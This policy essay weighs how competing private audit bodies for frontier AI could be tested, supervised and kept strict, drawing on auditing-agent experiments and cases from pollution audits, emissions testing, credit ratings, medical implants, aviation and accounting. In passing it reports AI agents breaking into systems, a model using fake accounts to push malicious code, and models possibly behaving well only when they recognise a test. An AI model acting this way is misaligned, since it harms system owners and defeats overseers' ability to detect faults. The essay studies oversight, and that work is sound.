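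To measure an automated auditor's error rate, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. In July 2025, Anthropic published tests of auditing agents on models that its researchers had trained to have hidden faults. An agent asked to investigate such a model and explain what was wrong succeeded in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. These results are well over a year old, and today's models would surely do better. The test is still useful because a licensing authority could set it for Alder's software, Birch's software and a team of human auditors, and compare the scores.

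In the largest recent case, the correct answers were not known in advance. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 records of its own cyber evaluations, and in July 2026 it reported three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling files for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January.

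Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and the company's model Claude then reviewed those. This second search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

Ball is right that AI makes new kinds of checking possible. One person reading a record a minute without a break would need more than 900 years to read 481 million records. The episode also supports his view that methods should be kept out of statutes. Anthropic replaced its July method with a better one within about six weeks, and a law requiring the first method would have slowed that down.

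The reliability of the second search is much harder to estimate. It found all four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about. By the same arithmetic, a search that catches only 47% of break-ins would still catch four out of four one time in 20, because 0.47^4 is about 0.05. So the result doesn't rule out that the search misses half of all break-ins. The result is even weaker evidence if the search's designers adjusted it until it found the four.

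Reading a sample of the unflagged records would not help much either. If people read 300 of the 472 million and found nothing, they could conclude that fewer than about 1% contained a break-in, but 1% would be more than four million records. A better check would be to plant a few hundred invented break-ins among the records and count how many the search found. An outside body could do this without telling the developer which records were invented.

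Developers currently do most of the checking of their own tools. Anthropic built the search, ran it on its own records and judged the results with its own model. Its August risk report includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. This may be useful as a first pass, but a blind spot in Claude could affect both its behaviour and its review of that behaviour. Ordinary paperwork for an outsider exposed the failure of the first search, which is a good argument for outside bodies, whatever methods they use.

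### What bodies would need in order to learn

Suppose six developers are split equally among three bodies, and after two years Alder's two clients have had four serious incidents and Birch's two have had 12. Alder may have the better method, or its clients may have been more careful before they hired it, had fewer customers, or built less capable models. With only two developers on each side and so many differences between them, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the method from that of the client.

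Letting developers choose which body audits them makes this worse. A careful developer may choose a strict body because it expects to pass, and that body will then look effective even if its audits achieve nothing. Assigning developers by lot would remove that bias, but with so few developers, the two most careful would still end up with the same body one time in five.

Bodies would learn far more by examining the same model. Suppose Alder finds ten faults in a developer's safeguards and Birch, working separately, finds 12, with six faults on both lists. Birch found six of Alder's ten, which suggests that its method catches about 60% of faults. Alder found six of Birch's 12, or 50%. If Birch's 12 are 60% of the total, the safeguards have about 20 faults. The two bodies together have found 16, so about four remain undetected.

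This calculation ranks the two methods and estimates how many faults both have missed, without waiting for a disaster. It works only if the bodies don't share their findings beforehand. It also underestimates the total if some faults are hard for everyone to find, because neither list will include them. Using different methods reduces that risk, so a licensing authority has good reason to want Alder and Birch to keep theirs different.

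Something like this has already happened on a small scale, although one of the two parties was the developer. AISI and Anthropic both studied Mythos 5 after the incident in AISI's tests, and published their findings together in October 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models recognised that they were in a test. If only one of them had studied the model, readers would have had one explanation and little reason to doubt it.

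One body with several clients can make the opposite comparison, as METR did with four developers for its Frontier Risk Report. Because the assessor is the same, differences in the findings are more likely to come from the companies. Somebody has to arrange both comparisons to learn about methods and developers. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, a second basic audit of each of the six developers would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total, a small sum for companies of that size.

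The bodies would also have to publish how they work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk mainly of auditors verifying safety claims, since there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try the same methods on their own systems, and scientists who stand to gain much less than company employees from faster development could dispute the findings. Outsiders could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, which they can't do from the verdict alone.

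She acknowledges that METR does not fully manage this itself. Its report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include the prompts or the code. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Someone worried about a race between developers might approve of the redactions, but they leave a rival body unable to check whether METR read the evidence correctly or to borrow the method with confidence.

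Some of what the bodies need to publish is less sensitive. Birch could disclose how many novices took part in its study, how it scored them, what baseline it used and how many planted faults its auditors missed, without revealing any questions about cyberattacks. It could release the questions once it stopped using them. But in a competitive market Birch would have some reason to refuse, because it competes on the quality of its tests. If publication were voluntary, the bodies with the most useful methods might well publish less than the others.

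Incident reports would need enough detail to be comparable. Ten break-ins in a million hours of agent use is a hundred times the rate of ten in a hundred million. A useful shared database would include how much each model was used, what counted as an incident, and how the developer searched for incidents. The bodies could then look across all six developers, rather than two each, for early signs that one kind of safeguard fails more often than another.

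Little of this would happen by itself, because a developer that already holds a certificate gains nothing by paying a second body to look for faults. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing for it, because it lets the under secretary order extra assessments. If the under secretary regularly had Birch assess models that Alder had just approved, without showing it Alder's report, the licensing authority would begin to learn which body found more faults.

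## Does competition between bodies raise or lower standards?

Alder and Birch would compete for clients as well as try out methods. Ball hopes this competition will keep their rules cheap and simple. Critics such as Weil fear a race to the bottom, in which bodies win clients by being lenient and standards fall everywhere.

The fear that competition will lower standards depends on three conditions: developers choose and pay the body that audits them, a lenient audit costs less and delays fewer releases, and outsiders can't see how rigorous an audit was. Removing any of these conditions would slow such a decline.

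Licensed AI bodies have no track record yet, but researchers have measured the results in several older industries where the inspected party also hires the inspector.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

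About half the factories carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 per audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, and the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

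Audits under the old system were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly $800. Some auditors probably never took the samples. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks showed that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

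The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to punish by cutting off their electricity. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was ready to act on them.

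The researchers changed several things together, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue that the parts depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay without doing better audits. With back-checks but no assignment, an auditor would still attract repeat business by being lenient. The accuracy bonus may have had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but this evidence is weaker because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time.

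Under the old system, the regulator could already strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report and void the reports that auditor had written for other factories, which is close to Ball's remedy for lax bodies. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and had to write their reports in a fixed format. Despite these strict rules, the audits were unreliable as long as factories chose and paid the auditors and almost nobody checked their work.

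### Emissions tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) measured what happens when one more competitor enters a market, which the Gujarat experiment does not show. It used 28 million car emissions tests carried out by 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not undercut one another, but they could please drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs were worth far more to a station than the test fee.

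Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the neighbourhood and for each car's age, mileage and model. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led the station to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Leniency increased with each rival up to the sixth.

Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that tested only their own organization's fleet, such as those run by police departments and utilities. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. This suggests that the leniency elsewhere did not come simply from neighboring stations teaching one another how to cheat. Among stations open to the public, competition increased leniency most at new ones. This is a bad sign for frontier AI, where every licensed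 body would be new.

Still, the number of nearby rivals explains only a small part of the problem. Earlier studies of an older kind of emissions test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Drivers' freedom to go elsewhere probably matters more than whether there is one more station nearby. If so, licensing fewer AI bodies would help only slightly unless developers also had less freedom to choose among them.

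Tougher limits may not help much either. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. New York also required stations to follow strict test procedures. These findings suggest that prescribing tests would not by itself prevent a race to the bottom. Even if a legislature specified every detail of Alder's cyber range, Alder could still run it carelessly for a client it wanted to keep.

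### Credit ratings

When a company borrows by issuing bonds, it usually pays a credit rating agency to assess how likely it is to repay. For a long time, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened to the two agencies' ratings as a third, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare ratings across them.

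Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share, and their ratings matched bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe investments. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

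Companies had little chance to shop around for ratings in this market, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public American corporate bond, whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency gives up short-term profit to protect its reputation only if that reputation will earn enough later, and a strong third competitor reduces those later earnings. Mistakes also take years to emerge, since many bonds run for a decade or more. Private governance bodies would face the same slow feedback, and a strict body, unlike these rating agencies, could lose the chance to assess the developer at all.

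In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding. They also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but after controlling for hidden differences between industries, they found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. Evidence on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators also weakened the temptation to inflate ratings, which suggests that supervision can offset some of the effect of competition.

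Becker and Milbourn also cite markets in which competition helped. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with the established agency, A.M. Best. Competition also seems to improve stock analysts' forecasts. Investors who use these forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out which were wrong. But in frontier AI, the developer pays for the audit, and a bad audit may go unnoticed for years.

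### Why kosher certifiers stayed strict

Kosher certification is the best example for people who think competition can work even when the inspected company pays. Timothy Lytton, an American law professor, tells its history in *Kosher* (2013). Food companies choose and pay their certifiers, and shoppers can't tell by looking at a biscuit whether its ingredients are kosher. In the early twentieth century, the American kosher meat trade was notorious for fraud. By the time Lytton wrote, more than 300 private certifiers were operating, and he considered the system reliable.

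He gives much of the credit to reputation and to the certifiers' reliance on one another. A biscuit may contain an oil certified by one agency and a flavouring certified by another. If either agency is careless, the one that certified the biscuit has made a mistake too, so agencies watch each other and can refuse certificates they don't trust. A minority of very devout shoppers also watch for errors and tell others about them. Food companies buy a certifier's symbol to win those shoppers, so a symbol they distrust is of little use. Many inspectors also share the shoppers' religious commitment.

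Lytton's account is a history, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the Gujarat experiment. But it shows that letting companies pay their own inspectors need not ruin standards if somebody else can punish lax inspection.

| Market | Who chooses and pays | How a bad verdict comes to light | Who can punish leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits | The factory | A second reading, within days | The regulator |
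| New York emissions tests | The driver | A retest or an undercover inspection | The state |
| Corporate credit ratings | The borrower, though the two main agencies also rate without payment | A default, perhaps years later | Investors |
| Kosher certification | The food company | Checks by other certifiers and attentive shoppers | Shoppers and other certifiers |
| Frontier AI | The developer, in most schemes | A second audit with private access, or an accident | The licensing authority, insurers and large customers |

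Frontier AI could come to resemble the kosher market in some ways. A company that builds medical software on a certified model depends on that model's certificate, much as a biscuit maker depends on the kosher certificate for the oil it buys. But few customers could judge an audit of a frontier developer, and the people harmed by an escaped model may not be customers.

A safe harbour would also weaken the role of reputation. A food company gains nothing from a symbol nobody trusts, but a certificate from a body nobody trusted would protect a developer in court as well as any other until the body lost its licence. Credit ratings have a similar weakness, because regulations set the ratings that many insurers' and pension funds' investments must have. A certificate that offered only a trusted signal, which is part of what Fathom promises, would depend more on customers' opinions.

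### Ball's remedy in numbers

To counter a race to the bottom, Ball proposes that when a body loses its licence, all its clients lose their legal protection. Whether this deters a developer depends partly on how many others use the same body.

Suppose a lenient body saves each client $10 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost a client $500 million. Each client has a 1% chance per year of causing a harm that leads the commission to revoke the body's licence. If the body has *n* clients and the risks are independent, each client's expected yearly loss, in millions of dollars, is:

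500 × (1 − 0.99^*n*)

A lenient body's only client expects to lose $5 million, which is less than the $10 million it saves, so the lenient body is cheaper than a strict one. If the body has three clients, each expects to lose about $14.9 million, and a strict body is cheaper. Ball's remedy therefore works by making each developer bear the risk of the others' failures.

| Clients of the lenient body | Expected yearly loss per client if every such harm leads to revocation | Expected yearly loss per client if 30% do |
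|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0 million | $1.5 million |
| 2 | $9.95 million | $3.0 million |
| 3 | $14.9 million | $4.5 million |
| 6 | $29.3 million | $8.9 million |

The deterrent is weakest for bodies with few clients. If three bodies shared six developers equally, each would have two, and leniency would still be marginally profitable. The deterrent would be even weaker for a specialist body with a single client, which is a problem for Ball, who wants specialists.

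The threat of revocation also has to be credible. If only 30% of serious harms led to revocation, the expected loss with three clients would fall to about $4.5 million and leniency would pay again. To deter those three clients, the commission would have to revoke the licence after about two-thirds of such harms. Ball calls the remedy "a blunt instrument" and intends its bluntness to make the commission reserve it for serious misconduct. But the more reluctant the commission is to use it, the less developers have to fear, and it is doubtful that governments carry out threats like this.

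The example also favours Ball's argument by assuming that a strict body will keep its licence. If each of Birch's clients instead had a 0.5% chance of causing a harm that ends Birch's licence, a developer that shares Birch with two others would still expect to lose about $7.5 million a year. Choosing a lenient body with two other clients would add only $7.4 million, less than the $10 million saving. The $500 million estimate of the loss may also be too high if a developer could get a new certificate from another body within a few months.

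### Rewarding bodies that look hard

A government could also pay bodies in a way that makes rigour profitable. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this in *Both Eyes Open*, using a mathematical model of Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection. In the main example, a regulator that invests bears an extra cost of 1 unit and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe developer, while one that doesn't invest catches none.

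In an evolutionary game theory model, developers race each other to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster. They see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how to behave. Some developers are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only under a careful regulator. Over time, regulators and developers copy their most successful peers.

In the model, the government can pay regulators 1.2 units in one of two ways. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching unsafe developers. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe developer. The table shows what regulators earn after costs.

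| Developers' behaviour | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails to sustain good behaviour when developers adjust to the regulator, although it looks like good value because government pays only for results. A careful regulator deters developers from cutting corners, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit. It then stops checking, and developers go back to cutting corners. With the vigilant payment, a careful regulator ends up 0.2 units ahead, while a careless one has to return its money.

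For the vigilant payment to work against developers who adjust in this way, it must satisfy:

*g* > *c* / (1 − *q*²)

Here *g* is the payment, *c* is the extra cost of being careful, and *q* is the chance that a careless regulator still catches an unsafe developer. If *q* is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If careless regulators catch half of unsafe developers, the payment has to be at least a third larger than the extra cost, because a careless regulator then loses the payment less often.

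The vigilant payment only partly solves the problem. If every developer is always safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 units and a careful one earns 0.2, so regulators can become complacent. If developers are never safe, careful regulators lose money, so a market that starts badly improves only slowly. A payment above about 2.8 units would make being careful worthwhile even then. But Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments also lead regulators to slow down developers when the danger is too small to justify it.

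They also compared the market of private regulators with a government regulator that was equally good at detection. The government regulator deterred more unsafe behaviour but slowed developers far more often when the risks were low. The market did better overall under uncertainty, largely because those private regulators gave up when they could not change developers' behaviour. That advantage depends on assuming that a government regulator would never relax its efforts, though a sensible agency might.

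A more serious limitation is that the model matches developers with regulators instead of letting developers choose, so it shows only when a regulator will make the effort to check for unsafe behaviour, not whether competition for developers would cause a race to the bottom. It also has 50 regulators and 50 developers learning from one another, whereas frontier AI would have only a handful of each. And the government must be able to discover unsafe behaviour that a regulator missed to know when to take its money back.

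The warning about bounties still matters because a licensing authority could create one by accident. If Birch reported 12 faults and Alder 10, the authority might reward Birch with more work. As developers improved, a good body would find fewer faults and look worse. Planted faults are a better measure because the authority decides how many there are. Revocation, by contrast, resembles an extreme vigilant payment, since a body can lose its whole business by missing a single danger. Bova and colleagues point out that few firms may want to enter a market on those terms.

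### Repairs that leave the tests alone

The Gujarat reforms changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. A legislature could copy these reforms and still let Alder use a cyber range and Birch use an uplift study.

Assigning bodies to developers would do most to stop shopping, because a developer could no longer give its business to a lenient body. It would also remove the pressure on bodies to keep costs down, and that pressure is one of Ball's main reasons for wanting several bodies. Bodies could instead compete for assignments from the licensing authority, which might, for example, assign more developers to those that found the most planted faults. The authority would have to assign each developer a suitable body, since one that knows only closed models may be little use to an open-weight developer. Assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms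 longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one surely would with a frontier developer.

Developers might object less to random assignment if they could veto one candidate, but a veto would weaken the reform. Suppose there are three suitable bodies, one of them lax. A developer that wants leniency and can choose freely will always pick the lax one. A random draw reduces its chance of getting that body to one in three, but a veto raises it to one in two, because the developer will strike out one of the strict bodies. Assignment also fits poorly with a voluntary scheme, since a developer that drew a strict body could leave, although it would lose its legal protection.

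Pooled fees, which Anthropic has proposed, would stop a developer from paying more for a friendlier report, but they would achieve little on their own. When New York fixed the price of emissions tests, stations competed on leniency instead. A pooled fee could also be too low. If the pool paid every body $400,000, Birch could not afford its $1 million audit and would have to do something closer to Alder's. The FRONTIER Act's ban on fees that depend on the result would also leave room for competition on leniency, because a disappointed developer could still hire a different IVO next time.

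Back-checks are cheaper and less disruptive than assignment. Suppose Alder reads the files on 200 suspended accounts and wrongly reports that staff acted in time on ten of them. If a second auditor rereads 40 of the 200 files, chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten errors. Nobody has to prescribe how many files Alder reads or how it chooses them, as long as Alder keeps its working papers.

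But this back-check shows only whether Alder did its work honestly and carefully. If Alder's cyber range is a poor guide to what novices can do, repeating the test will give the same misleading answer. In Gujarat, everyone agreed on how to measure smoke, so one visit could show that the auditor's figure was wrong. With frontier AI, Birch could repeat the assessment using its own method, but if the results differed, somebody would have to decide which method to trust. Letting bodies choose their own methods therefore makes leniency harder to prove, though it doesn't cause the leniency.

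Limits on switching are the hardest of these fixes to get right. A rule that kept each developer with its body for three years would stop it from leaving after a bad audit. But it would also trap the developer with a body that was slow or needlessly expensive, and the proposals by Ball and by Hadfield and Clark both rely on the freedom to leave. Forced rotation is not enough either. Gujarat required it but let factories choose their next auditor, so every auditor still had a reason to be known as lenient.

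A narrower rule would let developers switch bodies at any time but would pass any unresolved findings to the new body. If Birch found that a developer's monitoring missed its preview version and the developer then moved to Alder, Alder would receive that finding and could not issue a certificate until it had checked the repair. The developer could still leave Birch because it was too expensive, but would gain much less by leaving to avoid a finding.

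## Can government supervise bodies whose methods it does not set?

Back-checks, assignment and revocation all depend on a licensing authority that can recognise bad work. But one of the main reasons supporters give for using private bodies is that officials know too little to write the tests. If officials could not design a good uplift study, it is hard to see how they would know that Birch's was a poor one. Weil and Leicht both suspect that government would need much the same expertise whether it wrote the tests or supervised the bodies that did.

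The best argument that government can supervise bodies whose methods it does not set is that judging a method can be easier than inventing one. Most people who could not design a lock can still check whether it opens without its key.

### When judging is easier than inventing

Suppose an official gives Birch ten models to test. Five are harmless, and researchers have secretly trained the other five to give novices good help with cyberattacks. If Birch identifies only two of those five, the official has grounds to refuse it a licence without knowing how to run an uplift study. Somebody still has to make the test models, but a small team at a public laboratory could do that for every applicant.

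Having rival bodies also helps. If Alder and Birch reach opposite verdicts on the same model, at least one of them is wrong, and the official can ask both to explain their reasoning. If the explanations are too technical for the official, outside experts can assess them. The FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives' text, provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. IVOs would have to keep the material behind each report for at least five years and show it to the under secretary on request, so a panel could check the evidence as well as the conclusion.

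These methods work less well when the bodies share a blind spot. If three bodies each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If they all took their method from the same published paper, all three could miss it close to 30% of the time, and their agreement would falsely reassure the official. Test models have a similar limit, since they can contain only dangers somebody has already thought of. An expert panel can judge only what the body and the developer let it see.

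Supervisors in other industries have run into these limits, sometimes with fatal results.

### Breast implants

In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies check many medical devices before they go on sale. National authorities approve the certifiers, and each manufacturer chooses and pays one. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unauthorised silicone gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010.

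The law allowed TÜV to arrive unannounced, test implants and demand records, but did not generally require it to do any of these. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected.

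Auditors did not need to understand silicone chemistry to detect PIP's fraud. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, records that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its database but did not invent purchases of the approved gel. Its staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they heard that auditors were coming. A surprise visit or a telephone call to the supplier would have exposed the fraud.

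The authorities that supervised TÜV were further from the factory than TÜV was, but they could have asked for a list of its visits and would have seen that PIP had known about every one in advance. A supervisor can notice a weakness like that without being able to design a better audit.

TÜV has always disputed the blame, maintaining that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and never the implants themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* describes the company as another victim of PIP's fraud. The company also argued in court that PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' between 2002 and 2007, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, a supervisor who judged TÜV by results would have had no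 warning for about seven years.

The courts took even longer to decide what TÜV should have done. A French court found it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in October 2018 (Jones Day, 2019). The EU court had ruled in 2017 that certifiers need not routinely make surprise visits or check devices and records, but must take all necessary steps once they have evidence that a device may not comply with the rules. In a separate case, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable in 2021 (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of another 6,205, whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent much of the case to another appeal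 court, because the judges in Aix had held TÜV responsible for certification that began before the fraud did.

In 2013 the European Commission issued a recommendation on how certifiers should assess products and carry out unannounced audits. EU rules that took effect in May 2021 made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, along with tests on a sample of devices. They also required experts from the Commission and other member states to join national officials in assessing the certifiers. The rules still left many of the scientific judgements to certifiers.

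### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a supervisor with plenty of expertise can still miss a danger. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. These employees were less independent than Ball's private bodies would be, because they worked for the company they checked.

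Boeing had added software to the MAX that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In the original design, it could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing raised this to as much as 2.5 degrees at low speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but the transport department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers did not. Neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. A fault in a single sensor could trigger the software repeatedly, and this contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

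The FAA employed engineers who could have understood the danger, but they were working from an outdated description. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. A licensing authority for AI could easily rely on outdated descriptions too, because developers change models so often. An official might approve Birch's method for a model that only answers questions, and not learn that the developer later let the model run programs.

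A supervisor may hesitate to use its strongest power even when it has an estimate of the danger. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China and the EU had already done so.

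In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the conditions. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. The FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and assigns its own advisers to work with them, and managers may not interfere with these employees' decisions. Before the agency delegates safety work on critical design features, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law mostly prescribes who must tell the government what, although the last requirement also affects the tests themselves.

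These changes did not solve every problem. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The fault lay in manufacturing, not in the design work that Congress had focused on.

### Company audits in the United States

American listed companies choose and pay private accounting firms to audit their accounts. Until 2002, the profession largely supervised itself, and the big firms reviewed one another's work every three years. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's accounts, a clean review around the time Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, but the review did not cover the Enron audit.

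Congress responded in July 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. It shows how much inspection a supervisor needs even when it writes the standards itself. Because it does write them, it is not an example of government leaving methods to the audit firms.

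Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others every three years. They read the files of selected audits and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB's inspection report on KPMG (2026) explains that a serious deficiency in an audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest deficiency rates.

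| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four firms together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young (EY), one of the Big Four | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rates are not representative of all audits, because inspectors mostly choose the ones they consider riskiest. The rates also rise and fall over time. The Big Four's combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

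The sharp fall in 2025 could mean that the audits got better or that the supervisor got softer, and the figures cannot show which. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He puts the odds that chance alone explains EY's improvement at one in 6,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have left the Big Four at 14% to 17% instead of the actual 8%.

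Kramer points out that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff substantially. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, although the previous year's all had the same date. Firms can privately challenge draft findings, and Kramer suspects that some persuaded the board to remove criticisms, though he admits this is speculation. The law keeps the drafts secret, so outsiders can't check.

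His suspicion is reasonable, but the smaller firms' rates had been falling steeply since 2023, well before the board changed. The PCAOB could do much to settle the matter by publishing how many serious deficiencies its inspectors proposed each year and how many were kept. A licensing authority for AI should publish the same figures from the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a fall in reported deficiencies came from better audits or weaker supervision.

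In June, the PCAOB's chair set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). A new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). It mostly sets a process in which each firm identifies its own risks and designs its own controls, so inspectors will have to judge more methods that they did not write.

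### Would government really revoke a licence?

Arthur Andersen is the best-known example of an auditor losing its business. A jury convicted it in June 2002 of obstructing the investigation into Enron, and it gave up auditing listed companies that summer. Its American business had employed about 28,000 people, very few of whom had worked on Enron's account. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

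That same year, prosecutors had evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters. They agreed to drop the criminal charge if the firm paid $456 million and changed its conduct. Only four big audit firms were left, and a conviction could have reduced them to three.

A licensing authority for frontier AI would have even fewer bodies to spare. Suppose Alder, Birch and a third body have two clients each, and Birch loses its licence. If the other two each take one of Birch's clients, their workloads immediately rise by half. If a thorough audit takes five months, both developers would spend that time without a valid certificate, including the one that had done nothing wrong. If Birch was the only body that understood open-weight models, its clients might find no other body able to audit them.

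Under Ball's scheme, both developers would lose their legal protection, but he does not say whether this would include protection for harm that had already happened. If it did, revocation could expose them to lawsuits over years of past misuse, and a commission would be very reluctant to order it. If it did not, the developers could move to another body and might lose little.

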